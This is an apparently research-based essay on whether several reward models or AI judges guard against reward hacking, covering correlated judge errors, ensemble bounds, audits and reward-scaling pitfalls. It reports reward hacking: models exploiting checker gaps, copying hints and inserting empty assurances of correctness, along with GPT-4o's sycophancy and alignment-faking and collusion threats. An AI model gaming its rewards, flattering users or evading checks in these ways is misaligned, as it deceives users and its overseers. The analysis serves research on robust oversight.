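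Nuclear operating experience also counts against the strongest version of the criticism. The US database contains about 33 shared failures a year for 1997–2001 and about 3 a year for 2017–2020. Events that disabled every part in a group fell from five a year to one every two years. The plants kept their backups throughout, and the number of reactors fell by far less than the number of failures. Redundancy therefore does not inevitably lead to more and more shared failures. In Degonish's example, a second diesel generator reduces failures to start from about 2,220 in a million to 24 in a million, so the added complexity would have to be very dangerous to cancel the benefit.

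These figures are less helpful for judging a third or fourth backup, where Perrow's and Sagan's arguments are most plausible. The database covers equipment failures and doesn't record whether a manager took a risk because there was a spare. The falling number of events also makes the estimates harder to update. Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that there may soon be too few events for the current method to produce meaningful results. As plants become safer, estimates of the risk of shared failure depend more on old data and engineers' judgement.

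## What changes when failures are searched for

The failure rates of pumps and generators describe accidents, which happen without anyone looking for them. Training an AI system, however, involves trying many answers and favouring those that score best, even if they are bad.

Suppose three checks each approve 1% of bad answers, and their mistakes are independent. A bad answer picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. But if someone submits a million such answers, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, even though the checks are no less reliable. With three million, the chance is 95%.

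How much this matters depends on how many good answers the search also finds. If one answer in 1,000 is good and the checks pass all the good ones, a million answers contain about 1,000 good ones and one bad one that passes. If the task is so hard that one answer in 100 million is good, about 100 bad answers pass for every good one, and further attempts don't improve that ratio. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about AI systems that keep rewriting a program until it passes its tests. Once they accounted for the harm of accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

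Scoring makes the problem worse, because a search that keeps only the top-scoring answer will discard all 1,000 good answers if a single bad one scores higher.

Scores can also speed up the search. A combination lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks in the right position, a thief needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, a search can keep whatever fools the first check, vary the rest of the answer until it fools the second, and then do the same for the third. If each check takes 100 attempts to fool on average, fooling all three takes about 300, provided the tricks don't interfere with one another. Training is closer to this than to random guessing, since each round starts from what scored well in the last.

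*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well on a mathematical problem. Scores that varied smoothly sometimes guided it better than scores that moved in steps, such as a count. It also found loopholes in the scoring. For example, some checkers tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, and AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between those points.

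### Accidents and attacks

Computer security engineers have long dealt with failures that somebody is looking for. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's address directory, any of which can do the job if the others fail. Fires and hardware faults at different sites are close to independent, so the chance of losing all 13 that way is negligible. Guessing a separate password for each server takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as guessing one. But if the attacker finds a defect in software that all the servers share, breaking into 13 is hardly more work than breaking into one.

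They also consider two programs that watch a network for intruders. The chance that both miss an attack is an average over possible attacks, just as the chance that two separately written programs fail together is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and 10% are of a harder type, and each program misses 1% of the ordinary attacks and half of the harder ones. If their misses are independent within each type, both programs miss 2.5% of all attacks. Once attackers discover the harder type and use only that, both miss 25%.

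Neither program has become worse at detecting either type. Even without an attacker, training can shift the average in the same way by making answers that two judges both overrate more common.

### How much do judges overrate the winner?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on the damage when a system writes K answers to a prompt, J judges score each one, and the answer with the highest average score wins. Their judges include reward models. They break each score into three parts:

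score = true quality + offset for the prompt + error on this answer.

The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't affect which one wins. The error matters, and in the simplest case it has a part c that all the judges share and a private part u that differs from judge to judge. If these parts are independent and the private parts have equal variance, the error in the average score has variance

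v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

As with correlated sensors, adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged.

For an answer picked at random, the error averages zero. The winner's error tends to be positive, because being overrated helps an answer win. Leaving the offset aside, Afrin and Shihab prove that judges overrate the winner on average by at most

√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from how rare large errors are. If they are at least as rare as under a bell curve, the chance that a given error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). Among K answers, the expected number of errors above t is at most K times that, which falls to one when t = √(2v log K).

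The example below uses a shared variance of 0.2, a private variance of 0.8 and 100 answers. For the last two columns, we also assume that true quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Judges | v | Limit on overrating | Expected overrating | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
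| 4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

With 100 answers, four judges are much better than one, but adding more judges can't bring the limit below 1.4. A longer search reduces some of the benefit of adding judges. With 10,000 answers, the limit for unlimited judges rises to 1.9, the same as for four judges with 100 answers.

The expected overrating is well below the limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest of K draws from a bell curve is close to √(2 log K) when K is large, but the winning answer need not have the largest error, since it can also win on quality. Even with one judge, the winner is far better than an average answer, and in this example searching longer would keep improving it. Overrating alone is therefore not overoptimization. Quality stops improving or falls only if something else goes wrong. For instance,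 extreme errors may be more common than extremely good answers, or the easiest way to raise the score may be to sacrifice quality.

The limit assumes that the judges' scores are on a common scale, that their errors average zero over a specified source of answers, and that large errors are rare. The answers need not be independent of one another, and the search can depend on earlier scores, provided that the errors still meet these conditions given the search's history up to that point. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this last condition by moving the model towards kinds of answers on which the judges are badly calibrated. The limit therefore suits picking the best of K answers from a fixed model much better than it suits training.

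Another experiment tested real reward models on school maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. On 120 test problems, the average of five reward models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the single model that had looked best beforehand and 37% for a perfect judge. The test was hard because only 3% of the answers were correct. Using five reward models instead of one raised the rate of correct picks by an average of only 2.8 percentage points, but reduced overrating more clearly. In a separate test, which used another reward model's scores in place of true quality, four reward models from three model families had an effective number of about 1.5.

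An LLM judge can do reasonably well in ordinary tests and still be bad at choosing the best answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores. When it picked the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

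### Why agreement is not proof

Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and have some feature that makes every judge overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Without further assumptions, no calculation based on the scores alone can reveal a shared error.

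Disagreement between the judges measures only their private errors. In the example with four judges, the expected variance of their scores around their own average is 0.6. If the shared variance rose from 0.2 to 2, this figure would stay the same, while the panel's error variance v would rise more than fivefold, from 0.4 to 2.2.

Agreement can still be useful evidence if someone has measured from outside how often the judges are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

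Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a similar limit for training with an automatic checker. Even a complete record of the answers, scores and updates would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. A monitor that sees only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases.

The solution is to check some accepted answers against the truth, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so a model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted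 answers during training and used the results to steer the model away from wrong ones, the share of correct answers rose to 95.2%. The audits were always right, which would be much harder to achieve for essays or medical advice.

### Two noisy checks

Outside measures of quality, such as a human rating or a judge that is not on the panel, usually have errors of their own. Afrin and Shihab call these measures anchors. If an anchor rates an answer 1 point too low, every judge on the panel will seem to have overrated the answer by 1, so the anchor's noise looks exactly like an error that the judges share.

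Using two anchors can remove this noise. Let e be the error in the panel's average score, and a₁ and a₂ the errors of the anchors. An experimenter can measure the panel's error against each anchor in turn and calculate the covariance of the two results:

Cov(e − a₁, e − a₂) = Var(e) − Cov(e, a₁) − Cov(e, a₂) + Cov(a₁, a₂).

If the three errors are unrelated, only Var(e) remains, and this is the v in the formula for overrating. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, a single very noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.63, while two anchors gave 0.62.

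The method fails if the anchors' errors are related to each other's or to the judges'. If the anchors share mistakes only with each other, the panel looks worse than it is, which is at least a cautious error, but if they share the judges' mistakes, the panel can look better than it is. In the four-judge example, if both anchors contained the whole of the shared error c, the estimated variance would be 0.2 instead of 0.4 and would leave out the shared error. Using two more language models as anchors is therefore risky. Pairing a model with a program that checks exact answers is more credible.

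Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' scores correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they can't both have measured quality well on the open-ended prompts. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the method's guarantee was too weak to exclude even the largest error the scale allowed. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

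### Mean, minimum or unanimous approval

If a shared error adds 3 points to every judge's score, it adds 3 points to the mean, the median and the minimum. The choice among these rules matters only for errors that the judges don't share.

Suppose four judges score one answer 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all score another 6.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 7 to 6.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 6.5 to 1. Choosing by the minimum is better if the first answer has fooled three judges, while choosing by the mean is better if the fourth judge has misread it.

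Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are extreme cases of one formula:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

A large β gives nearly the mean score and a small β nearly the minimum. The first answer gets 6.9 when β is 100, 6.3 when it is 10 and 2.4 when it is 1. A popular compromise is to subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean, which matches the formula exactly if the uncertainty about the score follows a bell curve. For lopsided scores like these, the result can be badly off. With β at 1, the first answer gets −1, lower than any judge's score.

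A search can exploit each rule in a different way. Under the mean, it only has to fool one judge badly enough. If scores have no upper limit and one of four judges overrates an answer by 20, the mean rises by 5. Under the minimum, it has to satisfy every judge, which is harder, but this can favour bland answers that no judge dislikes and can let one unusually harsh judge decide nearly everything. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the minimum did worse than the mean when the panel was small or its errors were correlated, and they point out that the minimum uses only the lowest score. In Afrin and Shihab's maths test, neither the minimum nor any of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than the mean at picking correct answers.

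Requiring every judge to approve is the strictest way to combine pass-or-fail checks, and it rejects more good answers as the panel grows. If each judge independently rejects 10% of good answers, a panel of three rejects 27% and a panel of ten rejects 65%.

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, used this rule in an AI system that tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three models had to approve each proof, and 12 proofs reached them. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, so the system would have announced a solution three times if Gemini had been the only judge. No expert ruled on these proofs, but blocking them was clearly prudent. Any rule that required more than one approval would also have blocked them.

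In 10 of the 12 cases, however, the third model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned an error or a reply the system couldn't read, and the system recorded a rejection. Those proofs would have failed however good they were, and nothing alerted the researchers. A system like this should record a missing verdict separately from a rejection and raise an alarm.

### Limited searches and familiar answers

Real searches are limited, so this account may seem too pessimistic. A developer might pick the best of 16 answers, or stop training early. The formula for overrating partly supports this objection, because √(log K) grows slowly. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the limit by only 41%. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also describes a less aggressive search, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, and finds that it can reduce overoptimization when the reward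 model is weak.

The effect of training also depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a simulated task. At 10%, training kept improving correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the outset. Accepted wrong answers influence training in proportion to how common they already are, so a rare loophole may do little harm in a short training run.

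Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the score when a model's outputs differ from those of the original model. The difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. If the original model gave some answer once in a million times, a model that always gives it has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 1.4 points, so always using a loophole this rare is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than 1.4 points before the penalty.

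*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can work well if extreme errors are very rare and unrelated to true quality, but can fail if they are more common. Suppose the judge overrates a one-in-a-million answer by 1,000 points. Giving that answer 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10 points but produces a divergence of only about 0.08. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to produce such extreme scores, but the researchers doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

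Experiments with language models are less encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model against a judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the model exploited the training judge about as much at every weight, and no less than without a penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages unfamiliar answers, and many bad answers are familiar. In the digit task, the researchers had taught the model to copy hints before the main training, so a penalty for straying would have done little to discourage copying.

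Gradient regularization instead steers training towards models whose scores barely change when their parameters change slightly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that it worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments, apparently because reward models judge such models more accurately. But in a simulated task by Moya and colleagues, wrong answers that passed the checker still became more common under gradient regularization, while using audits to correct training made them rarer.

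## Do several reward signals make an AI system's reward robust?

A developer who adds a second reward signal hopes that it will catch the bad answers that the first one overrates. Using several signals is normal practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions signals for whether ChatGPT's answers are correct, helpful and safe, and for whether users like them. The argument that such a mixture is robust needs four premises:

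1. Each signal tracks what people want, even on the unusual answers that training produces.
2. The signals make different mistakes.
3. No signal has so much influence that the others hardly matter.
4. Disagreement between signals has consequences: training marks the answer down, or somebody investigates.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Ten judges that make unrelated mistakes provide little protection if an eleventh signal outweighs them all, or if nobody investigates when they flag a problem.

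### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several models. In 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization, and they reached different conclusions.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. It chose one answer from each pair, and five much smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set some of their starting values and the order of the examples. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate disagreement among human raters.

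They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. As scored by the large model, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single small model, or 75% when the data contained reversed choices. Taking the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimization, and so did subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. Taking the plain mean did not prevent it when the data were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for straying from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

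These conditions favoured the ensemble. When choices are reversed at random, each small model learns slightly different errors from them, and combining the models cancels many of these errors out. Human raters also make mistakes that follow a pattern. If they tend to prefer longer answers, all five models will learn to prefer them too.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preferences and varied the reward models more. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has been pretrained on a huge amount of text, and is then fine-tuned more briefly on preferences. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

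On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Despite these similar scores, when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

Ensembles benefited from those differences. When a single reward model chose among many summaries, its choice beat a summary from the original system on 85.3% of prompts, according to a larger reward model. Five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from different runs raised it to 90%, with about a third fewer losses than the single model.

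Some flaws persisted even with the varied ensemble. A chatbot trained with it came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Systems trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest would have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among reward models is useful for answers similar to their training data, but that the models can all make the same error on answers far from it.

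The amount of overoptimization measured also depended on the evaluator. The larger reward model, trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, detected less of it than a separate language model not trained on those preferences. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward can miss the same faults.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to the true ones, improving its score also improves true quality. It also derives how quickly averaging more reward models closes the gap. But averaging can only cancel errors that differ between models.

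Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school maths problems without giving it the answers. Its reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to say "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. At first the model evaluated itself, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

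The researchers then added evaluators from three other model families and averaged the four scores. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model learned to give assurances that most of the evaluators accepted. So the assumption that each signal tracks what people want was a good approximation only early in training.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate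 models from different companies. Models used as judges overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

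They also tested nine models as judges, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although their true scores on a multiple-choice version of the questions were 41% and 51%. The preference remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This is worrying for training because a judge that resembles the system being trained is likely to miss that system's mistakes.

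Differences between models can also help in training. In another of their experiments, larger models learned from labels written by smaller ones, and improved most on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained some of this pattern, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them. Goel and colleagues note that they found correlations and did not show that similarity is the cause.

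*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent judges a panel of nine models from seven families was worth. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that 100 people chose most often. By the effective-number formula used for sensors, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones.

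All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this to happen less than once. On 29 of those items, they all gave the same wrong answer. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so about 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although nobody could have picked that judge without knowing some correct answers. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges improved the first result by only 0.2 points. Asking all the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

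Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which might explain some of the shared errors. But the effective number was also about two on a task with clearer answers, in which the judges chose the better of two responses. Kohli also found that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the models. This comparison is less convincing because the majority of the human raters defined the correct answer, so they could hardly all be wrong together.

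Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. (Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run.) The paper also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses, with each model judging once:

| Panel | Effective number | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
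|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Adding the open-weight models to the six stronger ones doubled the effective number and slightly improved the vote. But the three strongest judges did better still, despite having the lowest effective number. Variety is therefore a poor reason to prefer a weak judge if a much better one is available.

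The errors of the three strongest judges had an average correlation of 0.56. Faulty reference labels could account for some of this, because judges that all answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels were faulty, every judge answered those items correctly, and the judges' real mistakes were independent. Judges marked wrong 8% of the time would then have an error correlation of about 0.48. The researchers tested the effect of bad labels and found little change, but they used the open-weight judges, which make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels matter less.

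Judges that appear to work differently can also share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges, which reason before giving a verdict, with two "decision models", which immediately return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%.

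The researchers also calculated that passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model would beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. It would save a lot of money, though, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as the decision models. The Decider is a fine-tuned language model from the Qwen family, so the two kinds of judge have more in common than is apparent from their outputs.

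### One signal can crowd out another

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

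This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the update also changed other things, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. The company did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. The explanation is plausible, though, because when rewards are added together, one can outweigh another. If flattery gains more from user ratings than it loses on the main signal, training will favour flattery even though the main signal correctly penalises it.

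One signal can also crowd out another by accident when the two use different scales. Suppose a safety check gives 0 or 1 and a reward model gives scores from −10 to 10. If a developer adds the two, an answer that fails the safety check can make up for it by gaining one point from the reward model, a twentieth of that model's range. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a paper on training medical chatbots, warns that signals with a large range can hide smaller but critical ones. It puts the signals on a common scale using each one's average and spread, measured before training because both would otherwise shift as the chatbot changed.

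The order in which rewards are added and normalized also matters. GRPO, a training method many developers use, compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1, which GRPO turns into −1 and +1. If the better answer passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2, which also become −1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces an answer that passes both checks no more strongly than one that passes a single check.

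*GDPO* (2026) identifies this problem and rescales the signals separately before adding them. In the example, passing both checks then earns +2 and passing one earns +1. In one of its experiments with ordinary GRPO, the reward for correct answers began to fall after about 400 training steps. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also rescales the signals separately, so that those with large scales don't dominate.

Rescaling can't make a safety check affect a group of answers that all pass it. If the check fails one answer in 1,000 and training compares eight answers at a time, more than 99% of groups contain no failure. That may be acceptable for a minor fault but not for dangerous medical advice. Rescaling also can't correct for a bias that judges share. If three of four judges overrate flattery, they outweigh the fourth even when all four have equal weight.

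### Disagreement without consequences

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none specifically reported sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the model. OpenAI followed the trial results over the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

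The trial was also a weaker check than it appeared. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn that kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well. In the engineers' terms, user approval was a coupling factor between the reward and the test. The testers' impressions were less precise but came from a different source. OpenAI has since said it will block releases because of such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

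During training, a formula can automatically adjust the reward when the signals disagree, as the variance penalty does in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a panel of language-model judges as the reward and includes the spread of their scores in the training signal. It also finds that the choice of judge affects what the trained model does, even when the written criteria stay the same.

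Disagreement between reward models could also serve as a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings of answers diverged as training went on, especially when the penalty for straying from the original model was small. A developer who saw this could stop training or collect new human ratings. But disagreement would not have revealed the habits that every reward model scored highly.

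In Kohli's panel, the majority was right 91% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63% when at least one disagreed, so a split vote is a good reason to ask a person. But the panel split on 68% of the items, so people would still have to judge most of them. Disagreement may also be a poor way to choose new examples for people to label. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment in which choosing examples this way improved reward models no more than choosing them at random. The researchers suspected that the reward models were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model.

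Researchers also use disagreement between judges to measure how far training has gone wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies, which counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is. The three models match human graders about as well as human graders match one another. A growing gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's is good evidence that training is exploiting the training judge. Having only a small gap is weaker evidence that training is going well, because all four judges may share the same errors.

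### Adding a different kind of check

Rentschler and Roberts tried another remedy for the collapse in their maths experiment. On a small share of the training problems, they gave the evaluator the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. With known answers on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed high throughout the long training run. With 1%, it slipped only slightly, whereas using three extra evaluators on every problem had not prevented the collapse.

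The form of the reward may help to explain why so few answers were enough. The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of saying "yes", which falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Suppose an empty assurance raises that probability from 90% to 99% on problems without a known answer, increasing the reward by about 0.1. When the evaluator has the answer, its probability of saying "yes" to a wrong solution might be only 1 in 100,000, which lowers the reward by about 11. Even if this happens on only 1% of problems, the average loss of 0.11 outweighs the gain. If the reward were the probability itself, the average loss would be less than 0.01 and the empty assurance would still raise the average reward. The 1% figure may therefore not apply to other kinds of reward, and it may also not apply to tasks harder than school maths.

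An exact check also needs protection from the other signals. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a program that checks maths answers by rule with a reward model that gives finer scores. Adding the two scores together worked poorly. Training worked better when the program sorted answers into right and wrong and the reward model's scores varied only within the range set for each group, in effect ranking answers without overruling the program. On problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, this method scored 56.5, compared with 54.0 and 54.5 for training with two AI verifiers.

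The different check can be very simple. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), a model trained on maths problems learned to satisfy a language-model judge much faster than it learned to satisfy an exact checker. Its answers became much shorter, and its results on new problems suffered. Adding a penalty for very short answers improved the best accuracy on new problems by 4.7%, making it 3.8% better than with the exact checker. An answer's length doesn't show whether the maths is right, but persuasive wording can't disguise it. However, the penalty closed only a loophole that the researchers had noticed, and another judge might have a different one.

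Reward signals don't back each other up when each one scores a different task, because each answer receives only one score. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports training a system on a mixture of maths problems and ordinary conversation. In one version, a program scored the maths and a reward model scored the conversation. In another, a single reward model scored everything, and the system kept its gains in maths and achieved most of the available improvement in conversation. So an exact check isn't always necessary, at least in a training run that ends before overoptimization sets in.

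A proof checker is one of the strictest exact checks. It tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof cannot pass by claiming that its conclusion is obvious. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people meant to prove. A check on only part of an answer leaves the rest open to exploitation, as with the checker that looked at only the last two digits. No program can test with the same exactness whether a reply to a grieving person is kind.

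For such answers, developers could look at what happens later. OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up within seconds, but bad advice about a job or a marriage is less likely to look good six months later. However, delayed outcomes arrive long after the training run and depend on much besides the advice. Like leptin in the control of eating, they are better suited to correcting a slow drift than to judging each answer.

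Forecasting is a useful test because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. All three tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be "yes". Comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed this shared error.

Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, though this overstates how much they shared faulty reasoning. Three forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will all be "wrong" by the same amount however it lands.

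People may share some of these biases. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on the same website made errors that varied by subject in a similar way to the models' errors, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. The comparison covered only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that human ratings and AI judges fail independently. The human forecasts were much more accurate overall.

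### Shared weaknesses in methods of alignment

Reward signals are one part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. If all the signals share a weakness, another alignment method might make up for it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far different methods share weaknesses. If the overlap is large, combining methods gives far less protection than the product rule suggests.

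Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. For example, a system might pretend during training to have the goals its developers want, or AI systems might collude. Capabilities might also advance very far or very suddenly, and judging a task might not be much easier than doing it.

Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are all fairly cheap for developers to adopt, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. In Dung and Mai's table, the same five conditions threaten all three methods, and collusion also threatens the two that rely on AI supervisors. Replacing human raters with AI judges, or using both, would therefore leave most of the same weaknesses in place.

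Dung and Mai found less overlap between debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Only one of the seven conditions clearly threatens both: a system may behave well in training and then apply what it learned in a dangerous way elsewhere. They recommend more research on combining the two methods, though they note that it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

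Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. They deliberately chose general conditions that are likely to affect many methods, so some of the overlap comes from that choice. A few entries in their table are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table marks one method, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. The grouping of the three cheap methods seems more secure, because all three train a pretrained model on judgements of its answers.

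### How far the comparison with degeneracy goes

A language-model judge and an exact check are degenerate in the biologists' sense because they are built differently and often give the same verdict, but respond differently to an unsupported assurance. Five reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds are closer to copies. Models from different pretraining runs fall somewhere in between, like duplicated yeast genes that have had time to diverge, and they gave somewhat better protection. Judges from different companies can seem different and still accept the same bad answer.

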